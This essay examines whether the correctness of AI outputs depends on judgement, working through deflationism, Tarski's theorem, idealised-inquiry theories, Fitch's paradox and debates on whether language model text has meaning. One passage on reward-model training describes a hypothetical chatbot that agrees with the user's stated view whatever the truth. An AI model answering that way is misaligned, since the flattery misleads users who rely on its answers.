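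3. So whether the claim is true does not depend on anyone's judgement of the output.

The first premise is about lead. The second must hold in all possible situations, because the conclusion is about what would be the case if people judged differently. Horwich accepts that it does for propositions. For a sentence, we must also hold its meaning fixed. The argument then gives the same result as the formula that o is correct exactly when w ∈ C(o), without reference to a truthmaker.

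Correspondence theorists object that deflationism cannot account for the "because" in "The claim is true because the sample contains lead". If the two sides of the schema are equivalent, it seems we could swap one for the other and get "The sample contains lead because the sample contains lead", which explains nothing. Horwich answers that we first explain why the sample contains lead, by its history, and only then use the schema to explain why the claim is true. Many philosophers also deny that we can swap equivalent sentences after "because", which blocks the objection. But "if and only if" is symmetric, so the deflationist needs a view about explanation to say which side explains the other.

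The schema makes the truth of each output exactly as objective as its subject matter, so it doesn't by itself make the output "Lying is wrong" objective. If lying were wrong only because a society disapproved of it, the instance of the schema for that output would still hold, but the output's truth would vary with the disapproval. Whether moral outputs have a judgement-independent standard is therefore a question about morality, which studying the word "true" won't settle.

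This challenges emotivists, who think moral sentences express feelings and have often added that such sentences are neither true nor false. Horwich advises them to drop that second claim and describe how people use moral words instead. Very roughly, they could say that the meaning of "X is good" consists in people asserting it when and only when they want X. Some philosophers resist by setting a stricter test for which sentences can be true or false, such as requiring that they express beliefs. Unless such a test succeeds, calling a moral output true is no evidence that it describes anything.

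### Outputs in an unknown code

An evaluator can use an instance of the schema only if she understands the sentence on its right-hand side. Suppose two AI systems exchange messages in their own code, and one reads "QX7 RRV 32". An evaluator who writes "'QX7 RRV 32' is true if and only if QX7 RRV 32" learns nothing about when the message is true, because she can't understand what she has written.

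A milder version of the problem arises in English. Suppose a chatbot wrote "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" yesterday about tube 14. A technician who puts those words into the schema today while discussing tube 15 will get the wrong truth condition. According to *Against Disquotation*, the standard deflationist strategy fails for utterances that depend on context and for psychological explanations that attribute failed actions to false beliefs.

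Horwich deals with foreign and context-dependent utterances by adding a condition. An utterance u is true if and only if p, provided that "p" is the correct interpretation of u. Interpretation means translating the words and then adjusting for context. If Pierre said "J'ai faim" at noon yesterday, an English speaker translates it as "I am hungry" and adjusts this to "Pierre was hungry at noon yesterday." Similarly, if the correct interpretation of the coded message is "The sample in tube 14 contains 3.2 mg of lead", then the message is true if and only if the sample in tube 14 contains 3.2 mg of lead.

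Floridi and colleagues, who assume a correspondence theory for simplicity, also require a language model's tokens to be interpreted, so this need isn't unique to deflationism. But it is more awkward for a deflationist, who has to say what makes an interpretation correct without relying on truth. If a correct translation were simply one with the same truth conditions, the account would be circular, since it uses translation to explain truth. Michael Dummett similarly objected that the instances of the schema can't explain both what sentences mean and what "true" means. Horwich compares the problem to having one equation with two unknowns.

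Horwich answers by explaining meaning in terms of use. Two words translate each other when the same basic regularities explain how speakers use them. For "red", the regularity might be that people apply the word to things they can see are red. This explanation isn't circular because it doesn't mention truth, although Horwich admits that the evidence about use may not always settle which translation is right. Whether use is enough to fix meaning, and whether a machine's regular behaviour counts as use, are questions for a theory of representation. Deflationists still need an account of content, even if they don't need a theory of what truth is, because the schema provides no standard for judging the coded message unless something fixes its content.

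### Tarski's theorem

A theory that consists only of an endless list of instances cannot prove some general claims about truth. Each instance of "If p, then p" is easy to prove, and so is the claim that the instance is true. But nobody can derive "Every sentence of the form 'If p, then p' is true" from the list alone, because a proof has finitely many steps and can use only finitely many items on the list. Horwich has proposed two ways round this problem. Zhang and Horsten (2023) reject one, a rule of inference with infinitely many premises. They interpret the other as an appeal to reflection principles, which roughly allow someone who accepts a theory, and knows that it proves every instance of a claim, to assert the general claim.

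It would be neater to replace the list with a definition. Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent language containing enough arithmetic can define truth for all its own sentences. For the language of arithmetic itself, the proof runs in outline as follows:

1. Give every formula a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers, which arithmetic can express.
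2. Suppose there is an arithmetical formula True(x) that holds of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. Writing ⌜S⌝ for the code number of S, we have for every sentence S: True(⌜S⌝) if and only if S.
3. Let D(x) be the formula "Putting the numeral for x into formula number x produces a sentence that is not true." This formula has a code number too, say d. Put the numeral for d into D(x) and call the resulting sentence L. L is about the sentence produced by putting d into formula number d, which is L itself. So L if and only if not True(⌜L⌝).
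4. By step 2, True(⌜L⌝) if and only if L. Together with step 3, this gives: L if and only if not L. That is a contradiction, so there is no such formula as True(x).

L would be an arithmetical version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

Tarski's proof that no arithmetical formula can define arithmetical truth limits what programmers can build. Arithmetic can describe the steps of any program. If a program printed all the true sentences of arithmetic and no false ones, the formula "The program eventually prints sentence number x" would define arithmetical truth, which is impossible. So any program that prints arithmetical sentences either prints a false one or leaves out a true one. This applies even to a program that prints everything a given proof checker would accept, so no single program can provide the whole standard for arithmetical outputs.

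A richer language that also talks about sets of numbers can define truth for arithmetic, using rules for "not", "or" and "every number". But it can't define truth for all of its own sentences. That takes a still richer language, and so on. English is harder to handle because it already contains the word "true". If a chatbot prints "This sentence is not true", the corresponding instance of the T-schema leads to a contradiction, so a deflationist can't combine the unrestricted schema with ordinary logic. Horwich at one point excluded such instances from his theory, while Hartry Field, another deflationist, keeps the schema and changes the logic.

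Stewart Shapiro raised a further worry about the deflationist claim that there is little to truth. If we add certain plausible rules for "true" to the usual axioms of arithmetic, we can prove that those axioms are consistent, which we can't prove from the axioms alone. If truth were as thin as deflationists say, it would be surprising for these rules to let us prove anything new about numbers. Field replies that "true" still only helps us state generalisations, and that stronger generalisations can have new consequences.

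Tarski's theorem is about what a language can define. The proof assumes that some arithmetical sentences are true and others are not, and shows that no arithmetical formula picks out the true ones. Nothing in the proof refers to what anyone thinks, so the theorem doesn't show that arithmetical truth depends on judgement. Anyone who doubts that some arithmetical sentences are true and others are not needs a separate argument.

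The theorem rules out one way of basing arithmetical truth on judgement, namely the proposal that an arithmetical sentence is true if and only if a particular AI judge, running as a fixed program, would accept it. The set of sentences such a judge would accept is definable in arithmetic, so the judge must either accept some false sentence or fail to accept some true one. A proposal of this kind could be correct only if the judge's verdicts were not definable in arithmetic.

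## The view that correctness is what good judgement would accept

Most philosophers who tie correctness to judgement hold that an output is correct when competent people with enough evidence and time would accept it. Such people are better judges than a single fixed program.

The case for the view starts from how people check outputs in practice. A technician who calls the output about lead correct relies on an assay, and if someone challenges her, she runs another. If every check anyone could ever run supported the output, it is hard to see what a critic would add by insisting that it might still be wrong. Cheryl Misak, a contemporary pragmatist, argues that once nobody could improve on a belief, there is no point in refusing to call it true. The view also explains why people care about correctness, because a clinician can safely act on an output that would survive every future check. It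 avoids the puzzle about what makes theorems true, since mathematicians have standards for accepting a proof whether or not numbers exist.

### Actual judges and ideal judges

The crudest version of this view says that correctness is whatever actual judges accept. Richard Rorty once wrote that truth is no more than what our peers will let us get away with saying, a phrase he later admitted was provocative. On this view, an AI's answer would be correct as soon as the raters approved it. Hilary Putnam gave the usual reason for rejecting such views. It was probably reasonable to accept that the earth is flat 3,000 years ago, and it isn't now, but the earth hasn't changed shape. Rorty also noted that people use "true" to give warnings such as "That's justified, but it might not be true." Such a warning makes sense only if a claim can be accepted now and still be false.

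Idealised versions allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) traces them to the American logician and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1878 that the truth is the opinion on which all investigators are fated to agree in the end. Peirce thought the meaning of a concept lay in its practical effects, so to call a belief true is to expect it to stand up to further investigation. He later made clear that inquiry need never finish and that nobody need ever actually agree. For him, truth is what endless investigation would tend towards, so holding onto a belief out of stubbornness doesn't make it true.

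In the 1980s Putnam proposed that a true claim is one that people would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions. He later gave this up, partly because of the word "ideal". To decide whether conditions for testing the lead sample are ideal, people must either step outside all human theories, which Putnam thought impossible, or rely on the theory they already have, in which case "ideal" means only "ideal as far as we can tell". Ideal conditions for the test surely include a working instrument, but a working instrument is one that gives correct readings, so the proposal relies on the notion of correctness it was meant to explain.

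Crispin Wright's notion of superassertibility does without a single ideal position. A claim is superassertible when somebody could obtain a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in the evidence. Let I and J be bodies of information that people could reach, and say that J extends I when someone could reach J by improving on I. Then:

**p is superassertible exactly when some I justifies p and every J that extends I justifies p too.**

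On Monday, the misprinted laboratory report justifies the claim "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." On Tuesday someone finds the misprint, so the claim, though reasonable on Monday, is not superassertible on that basis. The corrected claim, "The sample contains 2.3 mg of lead", is superassertible if Tuesday's justification would survive everything that anyone could later discover. Nobody on Tuesday can be sure that it would. A grader may have reached the right verdict without knowing that it is right, so even on this account her verdict is not the standard.

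Superassertibility gives the judgement-based view a precise form, though Wright did not claim that truth is superassertibility in every subject. In that form, the view shares with realism the claim that a majority, or today's experts, can be wrong. The two views differ on whether a claim can be true if even the best inquiry would fail to establish it.

### Dummett's argument from use

Michael Dummett argued that no claim people understand could be true in a way that was wholly beyond their power to recognise. His argument starts from how people learn and use language, and goes roughly as follows:

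1. Suppose that to understand a sentence is to know its truth condition.
2. Understanding has to show in use. Children learn a language from what speakers say and do. If two people used a sentence in exactly the same way in all circumstances, nothing would make it the case that they understood it differently.
3. Speakers use a sentence by responding to circumstances they can recognise. They assert it when they have evidence and withdraw it when the evidence fails.
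4. If a truth condition could hold without anyone's being able to tell, nothing in a speaker's use would show that she had that condition in mind.
5. So the truth conditions that speakers grasp are ones they could, in principle, recognise as holding.

A realist thinks the sentence "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807" is either true or false, even though presumably nobody counted and nobody ever will. On Dummett's view, a speaker can show what she would accept as settling the question, such as a dated manuscript, but she can't show that she knows what it would be for the sentence to be true if all such evidence were gone. He therefore declined to assume that every such sentence is either true or false.

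The realist can reply that the sentence is made of familiar parts. Someone who can count the sentences on a page in front of her, and who can talk about the past, has shown all the understanding she needs to apply the sentence to a page that burned. But a follower of Dummett will say that her performance with surviving pages can be explained equally well by supposing that she has learned only when to assert such sentences and when to deny them. Much therefore depends on the second premise. If understanding is a state of mind that causes use but goes beyond it, two people could use a sentence alike and still understand it differently. Many philosophers and linguists think of understanding in this way, and so they reject the argument.

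### Many coherent systems

Coherence theorists hold that a claim is true if and only if it coheres with a particular set of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes an argument by James Young that resembles Dummett's but has an extra premise. Young's argument starts from the premise that speakers can make a practice of asserting a claim only under conditions they can recognise as justifying it. The extra premise is that the only such conditions are that the claim fits what they already believe. This premise relies on the complaint that nobody can compare a belief with reality directly, but that complaint confuses what truth is with how people find it.

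Coherence requires more than consistency. If a laboratory's records don't mention tube 15, then "Tube 15 contains lead" and "Tube 15 contains no lead" are each consistent with the records, but they can't both be true. Coherentists therefore usually require that a set of beliefs entail the claim, or that the claim and the set help to explain each other. They disagree about which set matters. It might be what people believe now, what they would believe at the limit of inquiry, or what an omniscient being would believe. A realist can largely accept the last version, since an omniscient being believes whatever is so.

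Brand Blanshard argued for the coherence theory of truth from the premise that coherence is the test of truth. If truth were correspondence, he reasoned, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs could fail to match reality, and then coherence would be no test. But Nicholas Rescher pointed out that this follows only if a test must be infallible.

Bertrand Russell objected that too many systems are coherent. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits into some coherent set of claims, and a language model could now write such a set, including the trial records. Preferring the largest or simplest system doesn't help, because two systems could tie. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that philosophers often dismiss coherence theories too glibly. Coherentists can reply to Russell that the relevant system must be one that people believe, and nobody believes a system in which Austen was hanged.

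Ralph Walker asked what makes it true that people believe one system and not the other. If this is simply a fact about people, at least one truth doesn't consist in coherence. If it is true because it coheres with what people believe, the question arises again. We can't choose between the systems by checking which one contains the sentence "People believe this system", because any invented system, including the story about the hanging, can contain it.

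The same regress threatens every view that makes truth depend on ideal judges. If a claim p is true because ideal judges would accept p, then "ideal judges would accept p" is presumably true because ideal judges would accept that claim too, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this regress is harmless, since correspondence theorists have one too. If a claim corresponds to the facts, then it is true that it does, and this second truth also corresponds to the facts, and so on.

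The reply works for a list of equivalences but less well for explanations. A correspondence theorist starts with the lead in the tube. The lead explains why the claim about it is true, and that explains why it is true that the claim is true. The judgement theorist explains each item by the next one, so her explanation has no starting point. She can stop the regress by accepting, as a plain fact, that ideal judges would accept p. But then some facts don't depend on being judged, and she needs a reason to deny that the amount of lead is one of them.

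### Correctness as a social status

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, starts from inference instead of truth. In his view, which he calls inferentialism, a person understands "The sample contains lead" by knowing what would support it and what follows from it. Many of these inferences need no rule of formal logic. Anyone who understands the words can infer "This is a fruit" directly from "This is an apple."

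A clinician who asserts that a sample contains lead commits herself to that claim and to the claim that it contains a metal. Her colleagues can ask what entitles her to the claim, and she can answer by producing the lab report. Brandom describes the participants as keeping score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. On his view, correctness is a status within this practice, but he distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct, so a whole community can treat a mistaken claim as correct.

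Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that this view suits language models better than a correspondence theory does. A model that takes in only text is connected to the world through its training data, human ratings and its conversations, all of which people can alter. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the data with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model's outputs would probably describe apples that way. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that nothing guarantees a connection between the model and the facts. They recommend a consensus theory, on which truth for a conversational model arises from its interactions with people.

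Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of replies and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model gives each reply a score. If the reply that the raters preferred scores a, and the one they rejected scores b, the penalty during training is:

**penalty = −ln σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).**

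The penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred reply scores two points more than the other, and about 2.13 when it scores two points less. Training therefore raises the scores of whatever the raters preferred, and the language model then learns to produce replies that score well. Arai and Tsugawa regard a bad rating as a sanction, much like a colleague's challenge to an unsupported claim. They add that language models can now rate one another, so the practice could continue without people.

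The description of training is accurate, but it fits a realist account at least as well. Suppose the raters have the misprinted report and prefer "3.2 mg" to "2.3 mg". The formula will reward "3.2 mg", because it does not include the amount of lead in the sample. That is a good reason to say the ratings were wrong. Likewise, the apple example shows that bad data can train a model to produce false statements. Arai and Tsugawa describe people who alter the data as distorting truths about the world, which presupposes that apples have a colour regardless of the data.

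Brandom's views also fit poorly with a consensus theory. He rejects attempts to reduce norms to regularities in behaviour, because they erase the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. The same objection applies to treating a reward model as the standard of correctness, since a reward model summarises what raters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the pragmatists who have not embraced a pragmatic theory of truth, and in later work he held that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us.

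Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that this last view is hard to reconcile with their own. They also leave open whether a language model is the kind of rational agent that can take on commitments, and how a theory built on separate propositions applies to a system that computes with continuous numbers. The argument from isolation doesn't apply to a model that receives readings directly from a laboratory instrument, because those readings aren't anyone's opinion.

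### A flaw in the ice

A recent proposal keeps the word "true" but drops truth from the definition of knowledge. Its main example is a guide who has led groups across a frozen lake every February for twenty years. The temperature has been below zero for weeks, and he has crossed many times this winter. One afternoon he tells a colleague, "I know the ice is safe to cross," and takes a group over without trouble. But the ice has a hidden flaw, and half an hour later, on the way back, it cracks and someone falls in.

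In a second imagined world, the ice has no flaw, but the guide has made the same checks, has the same evidence and says the same words. If he has knowledge in the second world but not in the first, the difference comes from something he could not have detected. The proposal therefore counts him as knowing in both worlds. It defines knowledge as belief with enough justification for the stakes, and people who rely on such a belief must be ready to give it up when contrary evidence appears.

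Whether or not this is a good account of the word "know", the example doesn't undermine the standard of correctness. Suppose the output is "The ice is safe to cross", where "safe" means free of flaws that could make it give way under a group like his. The world without the flaw belongs to C(o), the set of situations in which the output is true, and the world with the flaw doesn't. The guide's judgement is the same in both, so it can't be what makes the output true in one and false in the other. Nobody could even describe the example without saying which world has the flaw. Under the proposal, truth still matters, for instance in working out whether someone's confidence is well calibrated. It just doesn't help to distinguish two people who have the same evidence.

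The example counts against tying correctness to actual judgement, but not against tying it to ideal judgement. The guide couldn't have found the flaw at 2:55, but a better-equipped inspector could have, and the whole group found it half an hour later.

The previous winter's ice in the same story is a harder case for the idealised view. It also had a flaw, but nobody noticed it before the ice melted in spring. Peirce called facts whose traces have vanished buried secrets. His defenders can reasonably reply that an inspector would have found the flaw if one had been there in time, but this ties truth to an inquiry that never took place and that nobody can now carry out.

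*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a different replacement for correspondence, on which a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what people experience. The essay treats an external reality behind experience as an unnecessary assumption. This view handles the accident well, since "The ice is safe" led everyone to expect a dry walk back. It handles the previous winter less well, because the belief that the ice was sound predicted everything people then experienced.

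In the discussion below the essay, a critic defends the idea of a complete description of reality that nobody possesses. He imagines a universe that is an N-by-N grid of cells, each on or off, with fixed rules that determine the next state. A large enough grid can contain thinking creatures made of patterns of cells. A list of N² ones and zeros describes the universe completely at each moment. Because the creatures are smaller than their universe, they could never write out the list, but they could work out the universe's rules and be right or wrong about parts of it.

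The essay's reply is that the list seems sensible only because we imagine the grid from outside. Creatures inside it could only make inferences about such a list, never have the list itself. But this shows at most that the list is out of their reach, not that it is nonsense. Mathematicians can prove things about prime numbers too large for anyone to write down, and few people conclude that those primes don't exist.

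### Fitch's result

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known. Since some truths are not known, there are truths that no inquiry could discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch had learned the proof from an anonymous referee's report of 1945, and scholars discovered sixty years later that the referee was Alonzo Church.

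Let Kp mean "Somebody at some time knows that p." Let p be "Last winter's ice had a flaw," and suppose that p is true but nobody ever knows it.

1. Assume that every truth can be known. That is, for any claim q, if q is true then Kq is possible.
2. By supposition, "p and not Kp" is true. It says that last winter's ice had a flaw and nobody ever knows that it did.
3. From 1 and 2, it is possible that K(p and not Kp).
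4. But suppose somebody did know that p and not Kp. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them, so that person knows p, and also knows that not Kp.
5. Only truths can be known, so from the second part it follows that not Kp. From the first part it follows that Kp. That is a contradiction.
6. So nobody knows that p and not Kp. Steps 4 and 5 used only logic and general principles about knowledge, so this holds in every possible situation, and K(p and not Kp) is impossible. This contradicts step 3.
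7. So if every truth can be known, no truth is unknown. In ordinary logic, it follows that every truth is known.

Nobody believes that every truth is known, so we must reject the assumption in step 1 unless the proof contains an error. Better judges would not change this, because steps 4 and 5 apply to any knower, including an AI system that could settle every other question. Suppose a chatbot prints "Last winter's ice had a flaw and nobody ever knows it." The sentence might well be true, but anyone who found out that the ice had a flaw would make the sentence false.

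Defenders of the judgement-based view have tried several replies. One is to adopt intuitionistic logic, which Dummett favoured on other grounds. It doesn't allow the last move in step 7, from "No truth is unknown" to "Every truth is known". But it still allows the conclusion that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. The guide's predecessors could then have guaranteed sound ice by making sure nobody ever learned of a flaw.

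Dorothy Edgington suggested that what must be knowable is that p is *actually* true, and that someone in a different possible situation could know this. An inspector who examines the ice in that situation can know that, in our situation, the ice has a flaw that nobody ever learns of. Timothy Williamson objected that the inspector cannot pick out our situation from the countless others like it, and that when she says "actually" she refers to her own situation.

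Others restrict the principle. Dummett applied it only to basic statements, which excludes compound ones such as "p and not Kp". Neil Tennant excluded only claims that nobody could know without contradiction. Critics call these restrictions ad hoc, and Williamson tried to revive the paradox within Tennant's. In his example, p is "There is a piece of Roman pottery at that spot," which is true but never known. The claim "p, and if anyone knows p, then the number of books on my desk is even" is then also true, because nobody knows p. Tennant's principle therefore implies that someone could know this claim. Anyone who did would also know p, so the number would have to be even. By the same argument with "odd" in place of "even", it would have to be odd. The phrase "the number of books on my desk" refers to the actual number, which can't be both, so Tennant's principle seems to lead to a contradiction.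 Tennant answered that knowing one of the two claims would imply a falsehood of arithmetic, so his restriction already excludes that claim.

If some such restriction works, every truth about lead levels and primes might still be one that good judges could recognise. But the restricted principle is no longer an account of what truth is, because the excluded claims can also be true, and something other than the judgement of ideal judges must explain their truth.

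### Detecting the answer or making it so

Even if all these difficulties were solved for some class of outputs, and an output in that class was correct if and only if the best judges would accept it, it would not follow that correctness depends on judgement. Colin McGinn, for example, objects that coherence theorists make the weather depend on minds, because they must accept that snow falls from the sky if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs. Coherentists answer that "if and only if" doesn't mean "because". They are right, but this also means that an equivalence alone can't show that truth depends on coherence, or that correctness depends on judgement.

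Wright frames the remaining question with a puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, the best judges might accept an output because it is correct, in which case they detect its correctness. Or the output might be correct because they would accept it, in which case their judgement determines its correctness. Correctness is response-dependent only in the second case.

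Wright adds conditions that prevent the second answer from being trivially true. If "the best judges" just means "judges who get it right", the equivalence holds for every subject, so it shows nothing about any of them. The description of the judges and their circumstances must be substantial and must not presuppose the answers they are supposed to determine. We must also be able to see that good judgement and correctness agree by reflecting on the concepts involved, without first investigating the subject. And there must be no better explanation of why they agree.

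Colour plausibly fits the second answer. Perhaps being red just is looking red to people with ordinary eyesight in daylight, and anyone who understands the word can see that the two go together. Some philosophers say something similar about taste or ethics.

Lead doesn't meet the conditions. To guarantee correct verdicts, a description of the best judges has to include instruments that respond accurately to lead, so it presupposes facts about lead. A description that leaves out the instruments, such as "trained chemists with plenty of time", doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, and only experience can show how often such chemists are right. The lead itself also better explains why they agree. When two laboratories test parts of the same sample by different methods and both report 2.3 mg, the obvious reason is that the lead in the sample affected both instruments.

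## The view that AI outputs say nothing by themselves

*On the referential capacity of language models*, by Baggio and Murphy, treats the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna", printed by a language model, as a false statement about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. A sentence can be false only if it has content. If the model's output has none, then there is no C(o), the set of situations in which the output is true. The output could then be correct or incorrect only as a reader interprets it, and two people who disagreed about a machine-written biography of Peano might only be reading it differently.

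### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. In Koch's retelling in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus might learn to imitate perfectly how these people use the word "coconut". Bender and Koller argued that it still wouldn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and so can't connect the word with coconuts. They thought a model trained only on text was in the same position, since it can learn only from which words tend to occur together.

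The story is about what the octopus knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller did not directly consider the separate question of whether its messages mean anything. If the octopus sent "The coconuts are ripe" to somebody on the beach, who then found only green ones, many people would call the message false however little the octopus knew. Bender and other colleagues went further in a 2021 paper, where they called language models "stochastic parrots" and wrote that if one side of a conversation has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of understanding it is an illusion.

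### From missing intentions to missing meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn this suspicion into an argument:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer had intentions of the right kind.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with examples. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though another reading was more natural. Similarly, in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," the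 pronoun "she" could refer to either woman, and only the speaker's intention seems to settle which.

Proponents of this view also need a more general argument, because some sentences, such as "Peano taught in Bologna", contain no pronoun. They argue that marks on a screen have no meaning of their own, and that people could interpret any set of marks in infinitely many ways. Conventions narrow this down, but a speaker still has to intend to follow one set of conventions rather than another. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita means the animal if the thought that led her to speak contained her concept of the animal.

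The claim that models lack such intentions rests on how they work. Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are selected because they are common, not because they are meaningful. Each token gets a number, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for words, and networks of the same design can learn from images, brain scans or proteins. When somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so. A model asked the same question calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks among them partly at random.

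Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model starts with the same list of numbers for every "bat", but it then computes a new list for each occurrence based on the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training can separate two words that are both spelled "racket", by moving occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" away from those near "din" and "banging". So a model can distinguish the two kinds of bat, although this doesn't show that it intends one of them. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, adds that a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the claim altogether and hold that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires like any other speaker.

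Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots probably do lack communicative intentions, but for a different reason. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, which scores text rather than the propositions it expresses. Suppose the scores favour agreeable wording, and a user asks, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P." The chatbot might print "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. Its only stable preference would be for the word "yes", which is very different from intending to tell someone that P.

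### True beliefs from meaningless text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why people learn so much from chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But the user takes it to mean the animal, because that reading makes the reply relevant and is more likely to teach her something. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote the sentence. They call the result "ersatz meaning". The belief she forms is her own, and it is true because bats fly.

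On this account, the output "Peano taught in Bologna" is not false, because it doesn't say anything. But a reader who treats it as ordinary English and believes it will form a belief that is false because of where Peano taught. So even on this very sceptical position, a judgement-independent standard applies to the reader's belief, though not to the output.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the interpretation that we can expect to benefit our knowledge most. That is sensible advice for a learner but risky for a grader. A grader who already knew that Peano taught in Turin could count the output as true by deciding that "Bologna" means Turin. To catch errors, a grader has to settle the interpretation before looking up the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that, at that stage, ordinary English is nearly always the interpretation we can expect to benefit our knowledge most,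 so their advice would give the same result in most cases.

Floridi and colleagues also hold that users assign propositions to a model's tokens. They argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem (how symbols come to be about things) without solving it. The models work on text that people have already connected to the world, and people connect the output to the world again when they read it. On this view, the Peano sentence is false only once a user has given it its usual reading.

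### Words with a history

Anyone who says the sentence itself is false has to reject a premise of the argument. Most critics deny that meaning requires intentions, but they disagree about what it requires instead.

Mandelkern and Linzen begin by imagining a picnic where ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a friend called Luke sends the same words in a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has only read one short article about Peano, which contained the same mistake, so if his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, it would be Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano himself. The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that such chains of use fix what names refer to.

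The text that developers use to train a model has the same history. If the chain continues through the model, "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because the name "Peano" leads back to a man who didn't teach there, even if the model has no information about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is plausible but don't claim to have proved it.

Kripke thought that each new user of a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain connecting the name to the emperor. Koch argues that a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts apply them. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green considers this strategy needlessly controversial.

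Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. Whenever English speakers have encountered water, they have also encountered the oxygen in it. The history of the word "water" involves both, but the word doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, since what they count as water varies with the experiment. Something besides history has to pick out the right thing, and on Kripke's picture that includes speakers' intentions.

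This is a good objection to the claim that history creates reference, but it is weaker against the claim that a model inherits reference that people have already established. Whatever made "Peano" the name of the man rather than his hat happened long before anyone trained a language model. Ostertag can answer that, on Kripke's picture, inheriting a name also requires an intention. The dispute is then about whether design can replace that intention, as Koch claims.

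Baggio and Murphy object that this approach covers only a narrow class of words. Names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", may be traceable to things in the world, but it is hard to say what "democracy" could be traced to, or which place "here" picks out when a model prints it. Even in the Peano sentence, the approach works better for the two names than for "taught". Baggio and Murphy think people, not words, refer to things. On their view, the sentence is false in a language where "Peano" refers to Peano, but only human readers can assess it, using their own grasp of the language.

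### Designers and a public language

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that Kripke's chains run through a model. He says training uses internet posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone could count the "and"s in a philosophy book without caring what Kant was trying to say. He thinks the designers' intentions give the outputs meaning. He imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and that their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message would refer to one of them, though nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Likewise, his thermostat displays a truth when it shows the right temperature, because somebody designed it to do that. Since ChatGPT's designers built it to give true answers, the output "Peano taught in Bologna" is false and also fails to do what they built the system to do.

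Wheeler's evidence about how models process text comes partly from asking ChatGPT, which is hardly an independent source. He also suggests that a model treats names rather like descriptions, which raises the problem Kripke found with treating names that way. If most of the training texts credited Peano with Gödel's theorem, the description the model associates with "Peano" might fit Gödel better, and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could be true. The Bologna sentence avoids this problem only if most of what people write about Peano is accurate.

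Stone and Stojnić object that designers don't choose what a chatbot's words express. The engineers behind an automatic station sign decided which words would report which data, but nobody at an AI company made such a decision about "Bologna". Wheeler could reply that designers need only a more general intention, that the output should be in English, and that the meanings of English words determine the rest.

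In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) recommends asking whether a model's outputs satisfy theories of linguistic content, rather than whether the model satisfies theories of mental content. English words had meanings before any present-day speaker learned them, so a system with no thoughts might still produce a meaningful sentence. On this view, "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because it means in English that Peano taught in Bologna, and he didn't. A sceptic will ask why the model's string counts as English when the ants' trail doesn't. The obvious answer is that the model produced its string because of other English sentences, while the ants' trail was a coincidence.

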